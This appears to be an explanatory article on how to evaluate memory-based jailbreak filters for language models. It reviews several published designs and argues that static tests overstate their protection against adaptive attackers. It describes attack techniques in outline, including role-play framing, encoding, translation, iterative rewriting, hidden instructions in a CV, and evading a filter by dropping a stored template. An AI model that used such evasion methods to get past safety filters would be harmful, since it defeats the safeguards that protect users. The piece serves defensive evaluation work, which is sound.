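# Testing jailbreak filters that remember past attacks: why they fail against adaptive adversaries

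## What a memory-based jailbreak filter is and what an adaptive attacker does

A memory-based jailbreak filter screens the prompts people send to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The filter stores prompts that attackers have used before, or rules drawn from them, and blocks a new prompt if it is similar enough to anything stored. An attacker who knows about this collection can write something that is not in it. Antivirus programs that look for the signatures of known viruses work in a similar way and have the same weakness.

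### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the place of a filter

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model comply anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, catalogues the usual methods. An attacker may ask the model to play a character who obeys no rules, or tell it to start its answer with words of agreement. The attacker may also disguise the request by encoding it, swapping a suspicious word for a synonym, or translating it into a language that the model's safety training barely covered.

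In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read for its user, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from the user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This can work because the model receives its instructions and data as one run of text, with no firm boundary between them.

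People use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. NIST applies "prompt injection" to any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a trusted prompt, and calls the kind that uses hidden instructions "indirect". Data sets also mix the two terms. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) stored 13,811 "jailbreak prompts" from a public collection that has "prompt injection" in its title. For testing, it is more useful to limit prompt injection to hidden instructions, because that settles whether the attacker is the user (a jailbreak) or an outsider (an injection).

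A filter is a separate program that runs alongside the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a detector checks either the prompt before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. If the detector flags something, the user gets a stock refusal. A memory-based filter usually checks the prompt, though some designs also compare the model's answers with stored examples of bad ones. If the filter misses a harmful prompt, the model may still refuse it because of its own training.

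Developers increasingly stack such layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, and adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate. That rate varies a good deal between systems. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a round of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, some leading models' safeguards withstood the families of jailbreak the testers tried, while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

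### The blocking rule

The simplest memory is a list of forbidden phrases. David C warns against relying on one, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways and the list can hold only some of them. Memory-based filters try to solve this problem by comparing something closer to meaning than to wording, and most use embeddings to do so.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network called an encoder, trained to give similar texts similar lists, produces it. The encoder that Alanova and colleagues mainly used turns every prompt, short or long, into 1,024 numbers. You can picture the list as an arrow in a space with 1,024 dimensions. The arrows for two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words should point in nearly the same direction, but nothing guarantees it.

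The standard way to compare two such arrows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. Their lengths don't affect it.

The basic rule follows in two lines. Write f(x) for the embedding of an incoming prompt x, and call the collection of past attacks the attack store. Then

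s(x) = the largest value of cos(f(x), f(a)) over all attacks a in the store

block x if s(x) ≥ t

where t is the threshold, the similarity at or above which the filter blocks. This is the rule that Alanova and colleagues state and test. Filters in the research literature elaborate on it in various ways, but most of what can go wrong with them is already visible in this form.

Only the nearest stored attack affects s(x), so a prompt that closely resembles one record gets blocked even if it looks nothing like the other 13,810. Adding a record can raise s(x) or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, a growing store therefore blocks more attacks and more harmless prompts. Alanova and colleagues ran their filter with a quarter of the store and then with all of it. On one set of English prompts, the share of attacks caught rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, and the share of harmless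 prompts blocked rose from 63.2% to 80.1%. That threshold blocks too many harmless prompts for practical use, but under this scoring rule neither share can fall as the store grows, whatever the fixed threshold.

A low threshold t blocks even prompts that only loosely resemble a stored attack, while a high one blocks little beyond near-copies. Alanova and colleagues tried a range of values and picked the one that caught the most attacks while blocking no more than about 1% of harmless prompts. For English prompts, with the same encoder and store, that value was 0.79 on one test collection and 0.60 on another, so an evaluator can learn very little from a threshold alone.

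### One prompt through the four parts

Every filter of this kind has four parts: a way to represent the prompt, a store, a comparison and an action. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) describe much the same parts in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, for what they call a vector defence. Such a filter can be very small. A proof of concept in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) consists of an off-the-shelf encoder, a short bank of known jailbreaks and a few lines of Python.

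Suppose a user types, "Play a grumpy lighthouse keeper and explain to me how to bake rye bread." To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder in this example produces two numbers instead of a thousand, and the store holds three old attacks. All the values are invented.

*Representation.* The encoder turns the prompt into (0.60, 0.80). After that, the filter uses only these two numbers.

*Store and comparison.* The filter computes the cosine similarity between (0.60, 0.80) and each record:

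| Stored attack, by type | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a character without rules | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| Tells the model to drop its earlier instructions | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |
| Hides the request in a code | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.28 |

The largest value is 0.80, from the role-play attack. That makes sense, since the lighthouse keeper is a piece of role-play too.

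*Action.* With t = 0.85, the prompt goes through to the model and the user gets a bread recipe. With t = 0.75, the filter blocks the prompt and the user gets a refusal. Blocking is the simplest action, but some designs do more. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) passes whatever the store does not catch to a second check, which compares the prompt with written summaries of attack strategies.

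An attacker can exploit this filter because it gives the same verdict to every text that the encoder maps to the same point. If the encoder maps a harmful request to (0.60, 0.80), the request passes at t = 0.85, just as the bread question does.

### Why the idea appeals

The main attraction of a memory-based filter is that it can be updated quickly. The usual alternative is a trained classifier, a neural network that has learned from examples to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so teaching it a new attack ordinarily means training it again. The operator of a memory-based filter only has to compute the new attack's embedding and add it to the store. If the same text arrives again, it scores exactly 1 against its own record, and the filter blocks it at any threshold.

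Alice, a company that offers a filter built on an index of attack fragments, advertises that security teams can patch a vulnerability in minutes without retraining. Chang and colleagues measured something similar. They started their filter with an empty memory and added the attacks that it missed when checking inputs but caught when checking outputs. After about 90 attack prompts, the share it detected had risen from 3.3% to 80.0%.

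Attackers also commonly copy working jailbreaks from forums and change only the request. A memory is nearly ideal against them because the template stays the same. The filter of Chang and colleagues flagged every prompt built on two well-known role-play templates. Jaiswal and colleagues expect embeddings to catch paraphrases of stored attacks too, but they also warn that attackers may write prompts to minimise their similarity to known ones. Testing is needed to determine which effect is larger.

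An operator can add the filter without changing the underlying model, and a single filter could guard against many kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues note both advantages of detectors in general.

### Static evaluation and adaptive attack

Two rates summarise a filter's performance. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals for which the attacker gets the harmful result within a stated number of tries. The false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of harmless prompts that the system blocks or refuses. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that blocked everything would have an ASR of zero but an FRR of 100%.

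A static evaluation measures the attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set of attacks created without regard to the defense being tested. Jaiswal and colleagues tested six small open models with each of five defenses, including their own memory-based vector defense, on the same 74 prompts. With the vector defense in place, the larger models still gave harmful answers to roughly 25–30% of the prompts. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, and it allows a fair comparison between defenses, but its attacks do not change in response to the defense.

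In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against the particular defense. Suppose a filter's operator filled its store with attacks from a few jailbreak forums. An evaluator gathers 200 more attacks from the same forums, each with a different goal, and sends each one once. The filter blocks 196. Even if the other four all succeed, the attack success rate (ASR) is 2%, and the operator publishes that figure.

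Now suppose an attacker reads the description of the filter and learns that it compares embeddings with a store of forum posts. The attacker rewrites one of the 196 blocked prompts, but the filter blocks it again. The attacker then drops the role-play frame that half the forum uses, and the prompt goes through. If 50 tries per goal are enough for 120 of the 200 goals, the ASR is 60% at 50 tries, although the filter's store and threshold have not changed. Both this figure and the earlier one are correct, but only this one measures the filter against an attacker who adapts to it. A filter that adds failed attempts to its store would be harder to probe in this way, at least in principle.

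In the threat model of *DoubtProbe* (2026), the attacker wants a prompt that evades the defense and also causes the model to produce an unsafe response, so the attacker maximises the probability of both together. A rewritten prompt that passes the filter still fails if it strays so far from the original that the model can't interpret the request, or if the model interprets it correctly and refuses. An evaluator has to test whether rewrites can differ enough from the stored attacks to pass the filter and still work on the model.

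Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, mostly of other kinds, using attacks tuned to each one. Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Researchers had seen the same pattern years earlier with defenses for image classifiers. Eleven of the 12 defenses use methods such as added instructions, extra training or trained classifiers, rather than matching prompts against stored attacks. The twelfth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The result is therefore strong evidence of how misleading static tests can be, but only indirect evidence about memory-based filters.

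Most published scores for memory-based filters come from fixed collections of known attacks, and few researchers have yet tested such filters against a determined adaptive attack. Someone deciding whether to rely on one has to work out what a low attack success rate (ASR) on known attacks implies about an attacker who has studied the filter.

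## Identifying what the filter stores and how it matches

An attacker who has studied a filter knows what it stores and how it compares new prompts with its records, so an evaluator should establish both before testing. Published filters variously store strings of words, embeddings, a language model's internal activations, worked examples or written rules. In many designs, a language model makes the final decision, and similarity to past attacks only determines what that model receives as input.

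An evaluator also needs to know how the designers made their test attacks. Most of the results below come from prompts written or tuned to defeat an unprotected model.

### Word patterns and sequence alignment

The simplest filters store word patterns, usually as regular expressions, which describe sets of strings, such as any verb from a short list followed by a certain noun. The open-source tool prompt-shield, which detects prompt injections, began with 26 detectors of this kind. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested them on 8,276 attacks from three academic benchmarks not used in their design. They caught 63% of the attacks overall. They caught about 92% of those that openly told the model to abandon its instructions, but only about 37% of those whose hidden instruction looked like an ordinary task.

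A regular expression either matches or doesn't, so one unexpected word can defeat it. prompt-shield's detector d028 gives a graded score instead. It compares words using the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find the most similar stretches of two DNA or protein sequences. It stores 187 word sequences in 20 categories of attack, which Munirathinam took from the older regular expressions. A separate table sorts words common in attacks into 15 groups of synonyms, such as one for verbs like "ignore" and another for nouns like "instruction".

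The detector lines up a stored sequence with the prompt and awards points for each step:

- +3 for two identical words
- +2 for two words from the same synonym group
- −1 for two unrelated words
- −1 for skipping a word in either text

To find the best way of lining them up, the algorithm fills in a grid. Call the stored words a₁, a₂ and so on, and the words of the prompt b₁, b₂ and so on. The cell H(i, j) holds the best score of any alignment that ends at the i-th stored word and the j-th word of the prompt:

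H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(aᵢ, bⱼ), H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1 }

Here, s is +3, +2 or −1, according to the first three rules, and the cells along the outer edge start at 0. The 0 inside the braces lets an alignment start at any point, so harmless text before or after the attack does not lower the score. The largest number in the grid is the alignment score. d028 normalises this score and flags the prompt if the result is above 0.6.

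Suppose the store holds the harmless sequence "hide the old map", and the prompt is "Kindly conceal the very old chart." If "hide" and "conceal" share a synonym group, and so do "map" and "chart", the best alignment scores 2 + 3 − 1 + 3 + 2 = 9, where the −1 is for skipping "very". A perfect match would score 12. If the detector normalises by dividing by 12, the prompt gets 0.75 and is flagged. If the prompt is instead "Kindly bury the very old drawing", and "bury" and "drawing" belong to no synonym group, only "the" and "old" match. The score drops to 5, which normalises to 0.42, and the prompt passes.

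Munirathinam measured the effect of adding d028 to the older pack. On a public collection of prompt injections, the number caught rose from 1 of 60 to 14 of 60, with no false alarms on 56 harmless prompts. On NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, false alarms rose from 3 to 13. A request to be shown the instructions for a chemistry demonstration can trigger the detector because it pairs a verb of revealing with a noun from the instruction group.

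The pack with d028 also caught all 30 attacks in a synthetic set, but Munirathinam had built that set knowing what the detector measures, and none of the attacks were adapted in response to d028's verdicts. In a separate small test, Munirathinam reworded attacks using words outside the 15 groups, and d028 caught none of them. All of this evidence comes from prompt injections and attempts to override a model's instructions. It shows how the matching behaves, but it is weaker evidence about jailbreaks that never use such vocabulary.

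### Nearest neighbours in a vector database

A vector database stores embeddings and quickly finds those closest to a new one. The filter that Alanova and colleagues tested uses one, as do security tools such as the open-source Vigil. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) compared this approach with trained classifiers, including one that used the same embeddings.

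Their database holds harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks. For each new prompt, the filter finds the k most similar records by cosine similarity, gives jailbreaks a positive score and harmless prompts a negative one, and takes the mean. With k = 1, the verdict is the label of the nearest record. An operator who finds that the filter blocks a harmless prompt can store that prompt with the right label, and the filter will then let it through. The basic rule doesn't allow this because it stores only attacks, so a new record can never unblock a prompt.

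Galinkin and Sablotny pooled 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. People had shared many of the jailbreaks online, and automated attack tools produced 126 of them. Galinkin and Sablotny used 80% of the pool to train the classifiers and fill the database, and kept the other 20% for testing.

| Detector | F1 | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector database, k = 1 | 0.793 | 12.0% | 3.1% |
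| Vector database, k = 10 | 0.754 | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Neural network on the same embeddings | 0.824 | 13.1% | 2.4% |
| Random forest on another encoder's embeddings | 0.833 | 21.9% | 0.9% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that were jailbreaks and the share of jailbreaks that the detector flagged, so a low value of either lowers it. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

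Training improved F1 by only about 0.03 on the same embeddings. The random forest had the best F1 because it rarely flagged harmless prompts, which outnumbered jailbreaks about ten to one, but it missed nearly twice as many jailbreaks as the database did. An operator who cares most about missed attacks might prefer the database. The table doesn't show which detector is better, because each has a different false refusal rate (FRR), and a fair comparison would set them all to the same FRR.

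The test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, which made the task easier than detecting new attacks. Galinkin and Sablotny also tested their random forests on two outside collections. The best forest reached an F1 of 0.96 on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks from sites such as Reddit and Discord. On ToxicChat, a broader set that mixes jailbreaks with other undesirable prompts, it missed 81% of the jailbreaks and its F1 fell to 0.28. JailbreakHub comes from the same research team as the largest part of the training data, so the training data may already have included much of its material. Galinkin and Sablotny did not run these two tests on the vector databases, but a store filled from the same sources could easily have the same problem.

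### Banks of model activations

A filter can store numbers that a language model computes as it reads the prompt, instead of an encoder's embedding. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) presents a system called Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard (MAAG), which stores hidden states on the theory that they carry information about a prompt's safety.

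MAAG keeps one bank of hidden states from attacks and another from harmless prompts. Write h_l(x) for the hidden state of prompt x at layer l, taken at the last token. The system first picks the layer at which attacks and harmless prompts look least alike. Given n pairs of an attack aᵢ and a harmless prompt bᵢ, this is the layer with the lowest average similarity:

l* = the layer l that minimises (1/n) Σ cos(h_l(aᵢ), h_l(bᵢ))

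For a new prompt, MAAG retrieves the most similar states from the banks. It averages the retrieved attack states into one list of numbers, A, and the harmless ones into another, B. It then labels the prompt as follows:

jailbreak if cos(A, h(x)) > cos(B, h(x)), and harmless if the inequality runs the other way

where h(x) is the hidden state at the chosen layer. No threshold needs tuning, but the rule has no way to signal that a prompt is unlike anything in either bank. Such a prompt gets the label of whichever average happens to be slightly closer.

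The label is provisional. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then simulate a conversation. One drafts a response and the other checks whether it suits the request, and they repeat this until a draft passes. The outcome is MAAG's final verdict, and MAAG also uses it to update the banks.

Leng and colleagues tested six attack methods on five open models, with 850 prompts per method. They used each model to generate the attacks against it, so the attacks targeted the underlying models and not MAAG. Averaged over the six methods, MAAG detected between 70% of attacks (with Llama2-7B) and 93% (with Mistral-7B). They also switched off parts of the system, in what researchers call an ablation. The full-system figures match those for Llama2-7B:

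| Attack | How it works | Memory matching alone | GPT-4o mini alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds a string found by a search that uses the model's gradients | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts from known jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | Has a second language model revise the prompt after each reply | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| DrAttack | Splits the request into harmless-looking parts | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
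| Base64 | Writes the request in a standard computer encoding | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Zulu | Translates the request into Zulu | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Each number is the share of attacks detected. Memory matching alone caught almost every AutoDAN prompt, but no Base64 prompts and hardly any in Zulu. The table only partly supports Leng and colleagues' conclusion that the system needs both components. Memory clearly helped against PAIR, but GPT-4o mini did better without it against DrAttack and Base64, perhaps because a wrong label from the memory misled the model that checks the drafts. Across the six attacks, GPT-4o mini alone detected 71% on average, the full system 70% and memory matching alone 50%. MAAG's headline results are therefore a poor measure of how well its memory works.

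The detection rates and the accompanying F1 values don't measure false refusals, because the test set contained only attacks. Leng and colleagues tested harmless prompts separately and report that MAAG rarely misclassified them.

### Retrieved examples for a model to read

Language models do better at many tasks when given relevant examples. Retrieval-augmented generation provides these by fetching stored texts that resemble the user's input and adding them to the model's context. In a filter, the fetched texts are past attacks, and the model that reads them can either judge the prompt or answer it.

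*Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAD, a system that uses a model to judge prompts. RAD retrieves known attacks similar to the prompt and uses them to infer what the user really wants and which jailbreak strategy the prompt uses. An operator can adjust the balance between catching attacks and letting harmless prompts through. Yang and colleagues tested RAD with harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. They report that RAD substantially weakened two attacks, PAIR and PAP, the latter of which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, while rejecting few harmless prompts.

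*RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data*, released alongside the paper, includes the filter's store of 10,991 records. Each record has a plain harmful request, a jailbreak version of it, an analysis and some guidance for the judge. The records cover only 892 different requests, so each request appears about 12 times on average, in different jailbreak versions. The StrongREJECT test requests do not overlap with those 892, but some of the attack methods in the test were also used to create the records. PAIR produced 1,995 of them and PAP produced others. A good result against PAIR and PAP therefore shows that RAD can recognise known methods applied to new requests, but not how well it handles a method missing from the store.

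Jailbreaks that follow a template consist of a core question and a wrapper that disguises it, so a filter can retrieve a known template, show the model one example of how to separate the wrapper from the question, and have the model judge the question alone. This works only if the wrapper resembles one the filter has stored.

Other designs do without a judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, store harmful requests together with refusals of them. When a prompt q arrives, the system retrieves the K most similar pairs, c₁ to c_K, and puts them in front of it. The protected model f then produces its answer from the whole text:

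answer = f([c₁, …, c_K, q])

The examples are meant to make the model refuse when the prompt is an attack. The model should ignore them when the prompt is harmless, and Chen and colleagues found no loss of performance on standard tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Since this system never blocks anything itself, an evaluator can test it only together with the model it protects.

The researchers began with 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests. To add a new attack, an operator applies it to a batch of harmful requests and stores the resulting prompts with refusals. In a pilot study on three open models, the choice of examples made a large difference. A known jailbreak called Skeleton Key succeeded in 53.4% of attempts with no defense, and examples of a different attack, ReNeLLM, reduced this only to 42.5%. When the researchers supplied four examples of the attack in use, the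 average attack success rate (ASR) fell below 10%.

Once the store held 8 to 16 examples of Skeleton Key or ReNeLLM, the retriever picked examples of the correct attack nearly every time, even among 50,000 other records. For each new attack in the main tests, Chen and colleagues stored 100 prompts and tested on another 100 made with the same method. Most of these came from the benchmark for Rapid Response, a defense that retrains on a few examples of each new attack. Their best headline figure is an average ASR of 2.5% across the three models, against a version of GCG. These results support the claim that a few stored examples can stop an already identified attack, though the pilot suggests that the filter gives much less protection against attacks nobody has identified yet.

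GuardrailAgent, by Chang and colleagues, stores past jailbreaks, summaries of attack strategies, and harmful answers that earlier jailbreaks produced. It first scores a prompt by its similarity to the three closest stored jailbreaks. In the second check, a language model consults the strategy summaries, which the system writes from research papers. Finally, the system compares the protected model's answer with the stored harmful answers before the user sees it.

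Chang and colleagues took their attacks from two public sources, JailbreakRadar and WildJailbreak. For attack methods that needed feedback from a model, they used the three models under protection, which they had chosen for their weak built-in safety. GuardrailAgent detected 93% to 94% of attacks overall, while the best existing filter they tried detected at most 73%. It caught all the role-play templates but only 70% to 77% of PAIR prompts, which have no template to recognise.

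GuardrailAgent searches the internet for public jailbreak collections and adds what it finds to its store, so an evaluator who uses a public test set should first check whether the store already contains it. The evaluator should also check whether the harmless test prompts are realistic. Chang and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate 1,000 harmless prompts, of which 100 were role-play, but real users' requests may resemble jailbreaks more often than these do.

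### Stored rules and strategies

Two prompts can use the same trick but share almost no words. Some designers therefore store a description of the trick, or a rule for recognising it, and have a language model check prompts against it.

*SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) keeps two stores. One contains attack patterns, each with a name, an explanation and a list of example prompts. The system retrieves a pattern if one of its examples is similar enough to the incoming prompt. Embeddings account for 70% of the similarity score and shared keywords for 30%, and the threshold is 0.5. The other store contains rules for analysing prompts, with the reason for each rule and the checks to carry out. A language model reads the prompt, the rules and any retrieved pattern, then decides whether to let the prompt through. If no pattern reaches the threshold, the model still judges the prompt using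 the rules.

Wang and colleagues built the memory from 858 jailbreaks and 300 harmless prompts. Whenever the system misjudged one, a language model revised the rules and tried again, up to three times. When the system correctly blocked an attack, a model that could see the stored patterns and rules wrote harder variants of it. Any variant that got through went back into the building process. This step resembles an adaptive attack, but Wang and colleagues used it only to strengthen the memory and did not measure how often such variants succeed against the finished system.

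The standard test of SafetyMem used five published attack methods on requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections of harmful requests. SafetyMem reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) on each of six models from between 14% and 27% with no defense to 0.02% or 0.03%. These figures are surprisingly small, since the two collections have about 920 requests between them and a single success in one pass through both would give 0.11%. Rates as low as 0.02% would require thousands of prompts per method, and an evaluator should find out how many prompts the test used before relying on these rates.

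A harder test used 483 prompts from WildJailbreak that Wang and colleagues had selected and reworked by hand to conceal their harmful purpose. With no defense, 84% to 89% of the attacks succeeded. With SafetyMem, 10% to 18% did, while the best rival defense on each model let through 39% to 49%. SafetyMem also refused 10% to 21% of harmless prompts. The attack prompts were difficult for any system that looks for obvious bad intent, but nobody had tuned them against SafetyMem.

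An ablation on the same prompts suggests what each store contributes. With LLaMA3-8B as the protected model, the full system had an ASR of 15.8% and refused 12.6% of harmless prompts. Removing the rules raised the ASR to 28.5%. Removing the attack patterns raised it only to 21.9%, but more than doubled the share of harmless prompts refused, to 29.3%. The attack patterns thus helped the model recognise harmless prompts at least as much as harmful ones.

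In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce false refusals. They argue that a filter with only attacks in its memory tends to refuse anything that resembles them. Each record in their system, called a cell, lists conditions that justify blocking a request and describes similar requests that the filter should allow. For instance, a cell about weapons requests disguised as fiction or research has the filter block those that seek operational detail and allow questions about defensive safety measures. Every cell also records the attack strategy, the action requested and the type of harm. For AI agents, which can use tools, it adds a description of the action and of when that action is safe.

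The matching has three steps. The system embeds the prompt and retrieves the 15 cells with the highest cosine similarity, which it rescales to run from 0 to 1:

s(x, m) = (1 + cos(φ(x), φ(m))) / 2

where φ(x) is the embedding of the prompt and φ(m) that of the cell. A language model then discards cells that do not really apply. Finally, the same model, in a separate call, reads the prompt with the remaining cells and decides whether to block it. Similarity again only selects the reading material. An attacker has to mislead a language model as well as avoid a match.

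Choi and colleagues filled the memory from 80 HarmBench requests and a harmless counterpart to each, and froze it. They tested on the other 320 requests, disguised with each of six attack methods, and on 320 harmless counterparts. Besides PAIR and PAP, the methods were:

- TAP, which explores many revisions of a prompt at once, as branches of a tree
- ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in a task such as completing code
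- FlipAttack, which reverses the order of letters or words
- AutoDAN-Turbo, which keeps a library of strategies that have worked before and retrieves from it, so here the attacker has a memory too

They also ran RAD and several trained classifiers on the same prompts. GuardReasoner, a fine-tuned language model, had the highest F1 of those classifiers against four of the six methods. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each method.

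| Attack | No guard | GuardReasoner | RAD | MEMBRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 91.9% | 21.3% | 36.9% | 16.0% |
| PAP | 87.2% | 30.9% | 45.9% | 22.3% |
| TAP | 93.8% | 29.1% | 30.0% | 8.2% |
| ReNeLLM | 76.9% | 60.6% | 11.3% | 0.3% |
| FlipAttack | 81.3% | 7.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 88.4% | 19.1% | 60.6% | 20.5% |
| *Harmless prompts refused* | 0.9–1.6% | 6.9–7.2% | 2.8–4.4% | 2.9–6.1% |

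RAD's ASR ranges from 11.3% on ReNeLLM to 60.6% on AutoDAN-Turbo, so any single figure for it depends heavily on the tester's choice of attacks. GuardReasoner shows nearly the opposite pattern, letting through 60.6% of ReNeLLM prompts but only 19.1% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. The rerun may be somewhat unfair to RAD. Choi and colleagues started memory-based guards with an empty store and filled it from the small warm-up set. If they did so for RAD as well, it had far fewer records than the 10,991 in its own database.

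MEMBRANE was the most balanced of the systems, but these attacks did not adapt to it. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, ran each attack method against the protected model, Qwen3-8B, while a scorer graded the replies. The search stopped when an attack scored high enough or ran out of tries. Choi and colleagues kept the best prompt and tested every defense on the same prompts. This makes the comparison between defenses fair, but it also means that PAIR and TAP, which work by learning from refusals, received none from MEMBRANE. The 16.0% for PAIR is the success rate of prompts tuned to Qwen3-8B, and PAIR might do better with feedback from MEMBRANE.

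The memory also held examples of the attack methods, though the requests were new. When Choi and colleagues filled the memory with examples of one method and tested it on another, F1 averaged 80.8%, compared with 92.8% when the method was the same. (Their F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks refused and the share of harmless prompts allowed.) The cells therefore work on other methods, but less well.

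The results were weaker on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. MEMBRANE's ASR ranged from 0.9% for FlipAttack to 53.2% for PAP, and it refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks. GuardAgent, an older memory-based guard, let through only 35.8% of PAP tasks but refused 52.3% of the harmless ones. Removing the paired conditions from MEMBRANE's cells also lowered its ASR, averaged over all the attacks and the undisguised tasks, from 25.9% to 19.4%, but raised refusals of harmless tasks from 6.3% to 20.5%.

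The paired conditions could also help an attacker. Anyone who obtained them would have a written description of requests that the filter allows, and could disguise a harmful request to match. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it. They did test the memory while it learned from live traffic and after an attacker had planted false records in it, but neither test included an attacker who rewrote prompts to get around the guard.

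For an evaluator choosing where to start, the main differences between the designs are these:

| Design | What it stores | How it compares | Best reported result | Adaptive attack on the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d028 | 187 word sequences and 15 synonym groups | Alignment score above 0.6 | With the older pack, all 30 attacks in its designer's own set, but 14 of 60 in a public one | Yes, a small test that defeated it |
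| Vector database | Embeddings of jailbreaks and harmless prompts | Labels of the k nearest records | F1 of 0.793 | None in the main tests |
| MAAG | Hidden states of attacks and harmless prompts | The closer of two averages, then a check by two model agents | 93% of attacks detected, with Mistral-7B | None in the main tests |
| RAD | Attacks with analysis and guidance | Retrieval, then a model infers the request and strategy | ASR of 11.3% on ReNeLLM, in the rerun | The abstract and data release mention none |
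| Safety Context Retrieval | Harmful requests with refusals | Retrieval, then the protected model answers | ASR of 2.5% on a version of GCG | None in the main set-up |
| GuardrailAgent | Jailbreaks, strategy summaries and harmful answers | Similarity to the three closest prompts, then a model's analysis | 94% of attacks detected | None in the main tests |
| SafetyMem | Attack patterns with examples, and rules | Similarity above 0.5 retrieves a pattern, then a model decides | ASR of 0.02% on standard attacks and 10% on concealed ones | None; variants aimed at the memory served only to build it |
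| MEMBRANE | Paired conditions for blocking and allowing | Cosine retrieval, then two checks by a model | ASR of 0.0% on FlipAttack | None; attacks targeted the unguarded model |

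## Why matching against past attacks leaves an attacker room

With so few adaptive tests to go on, the case for doubting memory-based filters rests largely on an argument. It has five steps:

1. The attacker needs a prompt that passes the filter and still works on the model. The attack store limits only which prompts pass.
2. Each record blocks a limited region of the embedding space, so a store of ordinary size may leave most of that space open.
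3. A lower threshold enlarges the regions, but the filter then blocks more harmless prompts.
4. The attacker can try many times and needs only one success.
5. The attacker chooses a method after the operator has filled the store, so the frequency of a method in past attacks is a poor guide to future ones.

The coverage step of the argument proves less than it first seems to. Defenders also have a serious reply to the whole argument, which is that attackers keep recombining a limited set of tricks.

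### Passing the filter and still working

Consider two sets of prompts. One contains every prompt that scores below the filter's threshold. The other contains every prompt that would get the harmful answer from the model if there were no filter. The attacker needs a single prompt that belongs to both. If the attacker draws rewrites at random, each one succeeds with probability

Pr(success) = Pr(passes) × Pr(works, given that it passes)

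Adding records to the store lets fewer prompts through the filter, but it usually doesn't change how the model responds to those that pass, so a jailbreak that gets through still works. Safety Context Retrieval is an exception because it puts its records in the model's context and can therefore affect which jailbreaks work. The filter is secure only if every working jailbreak scores at or above the threshold, including those nobody has written yet.

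An attack that works on the model and doesn't resemble a stored one will get past the filter almost by definition, but that doesn't show that the two conditions are easy to meet together. The wording that makes a jailbreak work may also make it resemble a stored one. Some evidence for this conflict comes from semantic caches, which store a model's past answers and reuse one when a new question's embedding is close enough to an old question's. An attacker can try to plant a malicious answer in the cache for later users to receive. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LaCache* that this attacker fully controls the query but has much less control over the model's reply, which must differ from the honest answer and still look plausible from its first words. Their defense compares the opening of the stored answer with the opening of a fresh one. It reduced successful attacks to near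 zero while keeping over 90% of the cache's legitimate matches.

In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who adapted to another cache defense. The prompts that evaded it rarely made the model produce the malicious answer.

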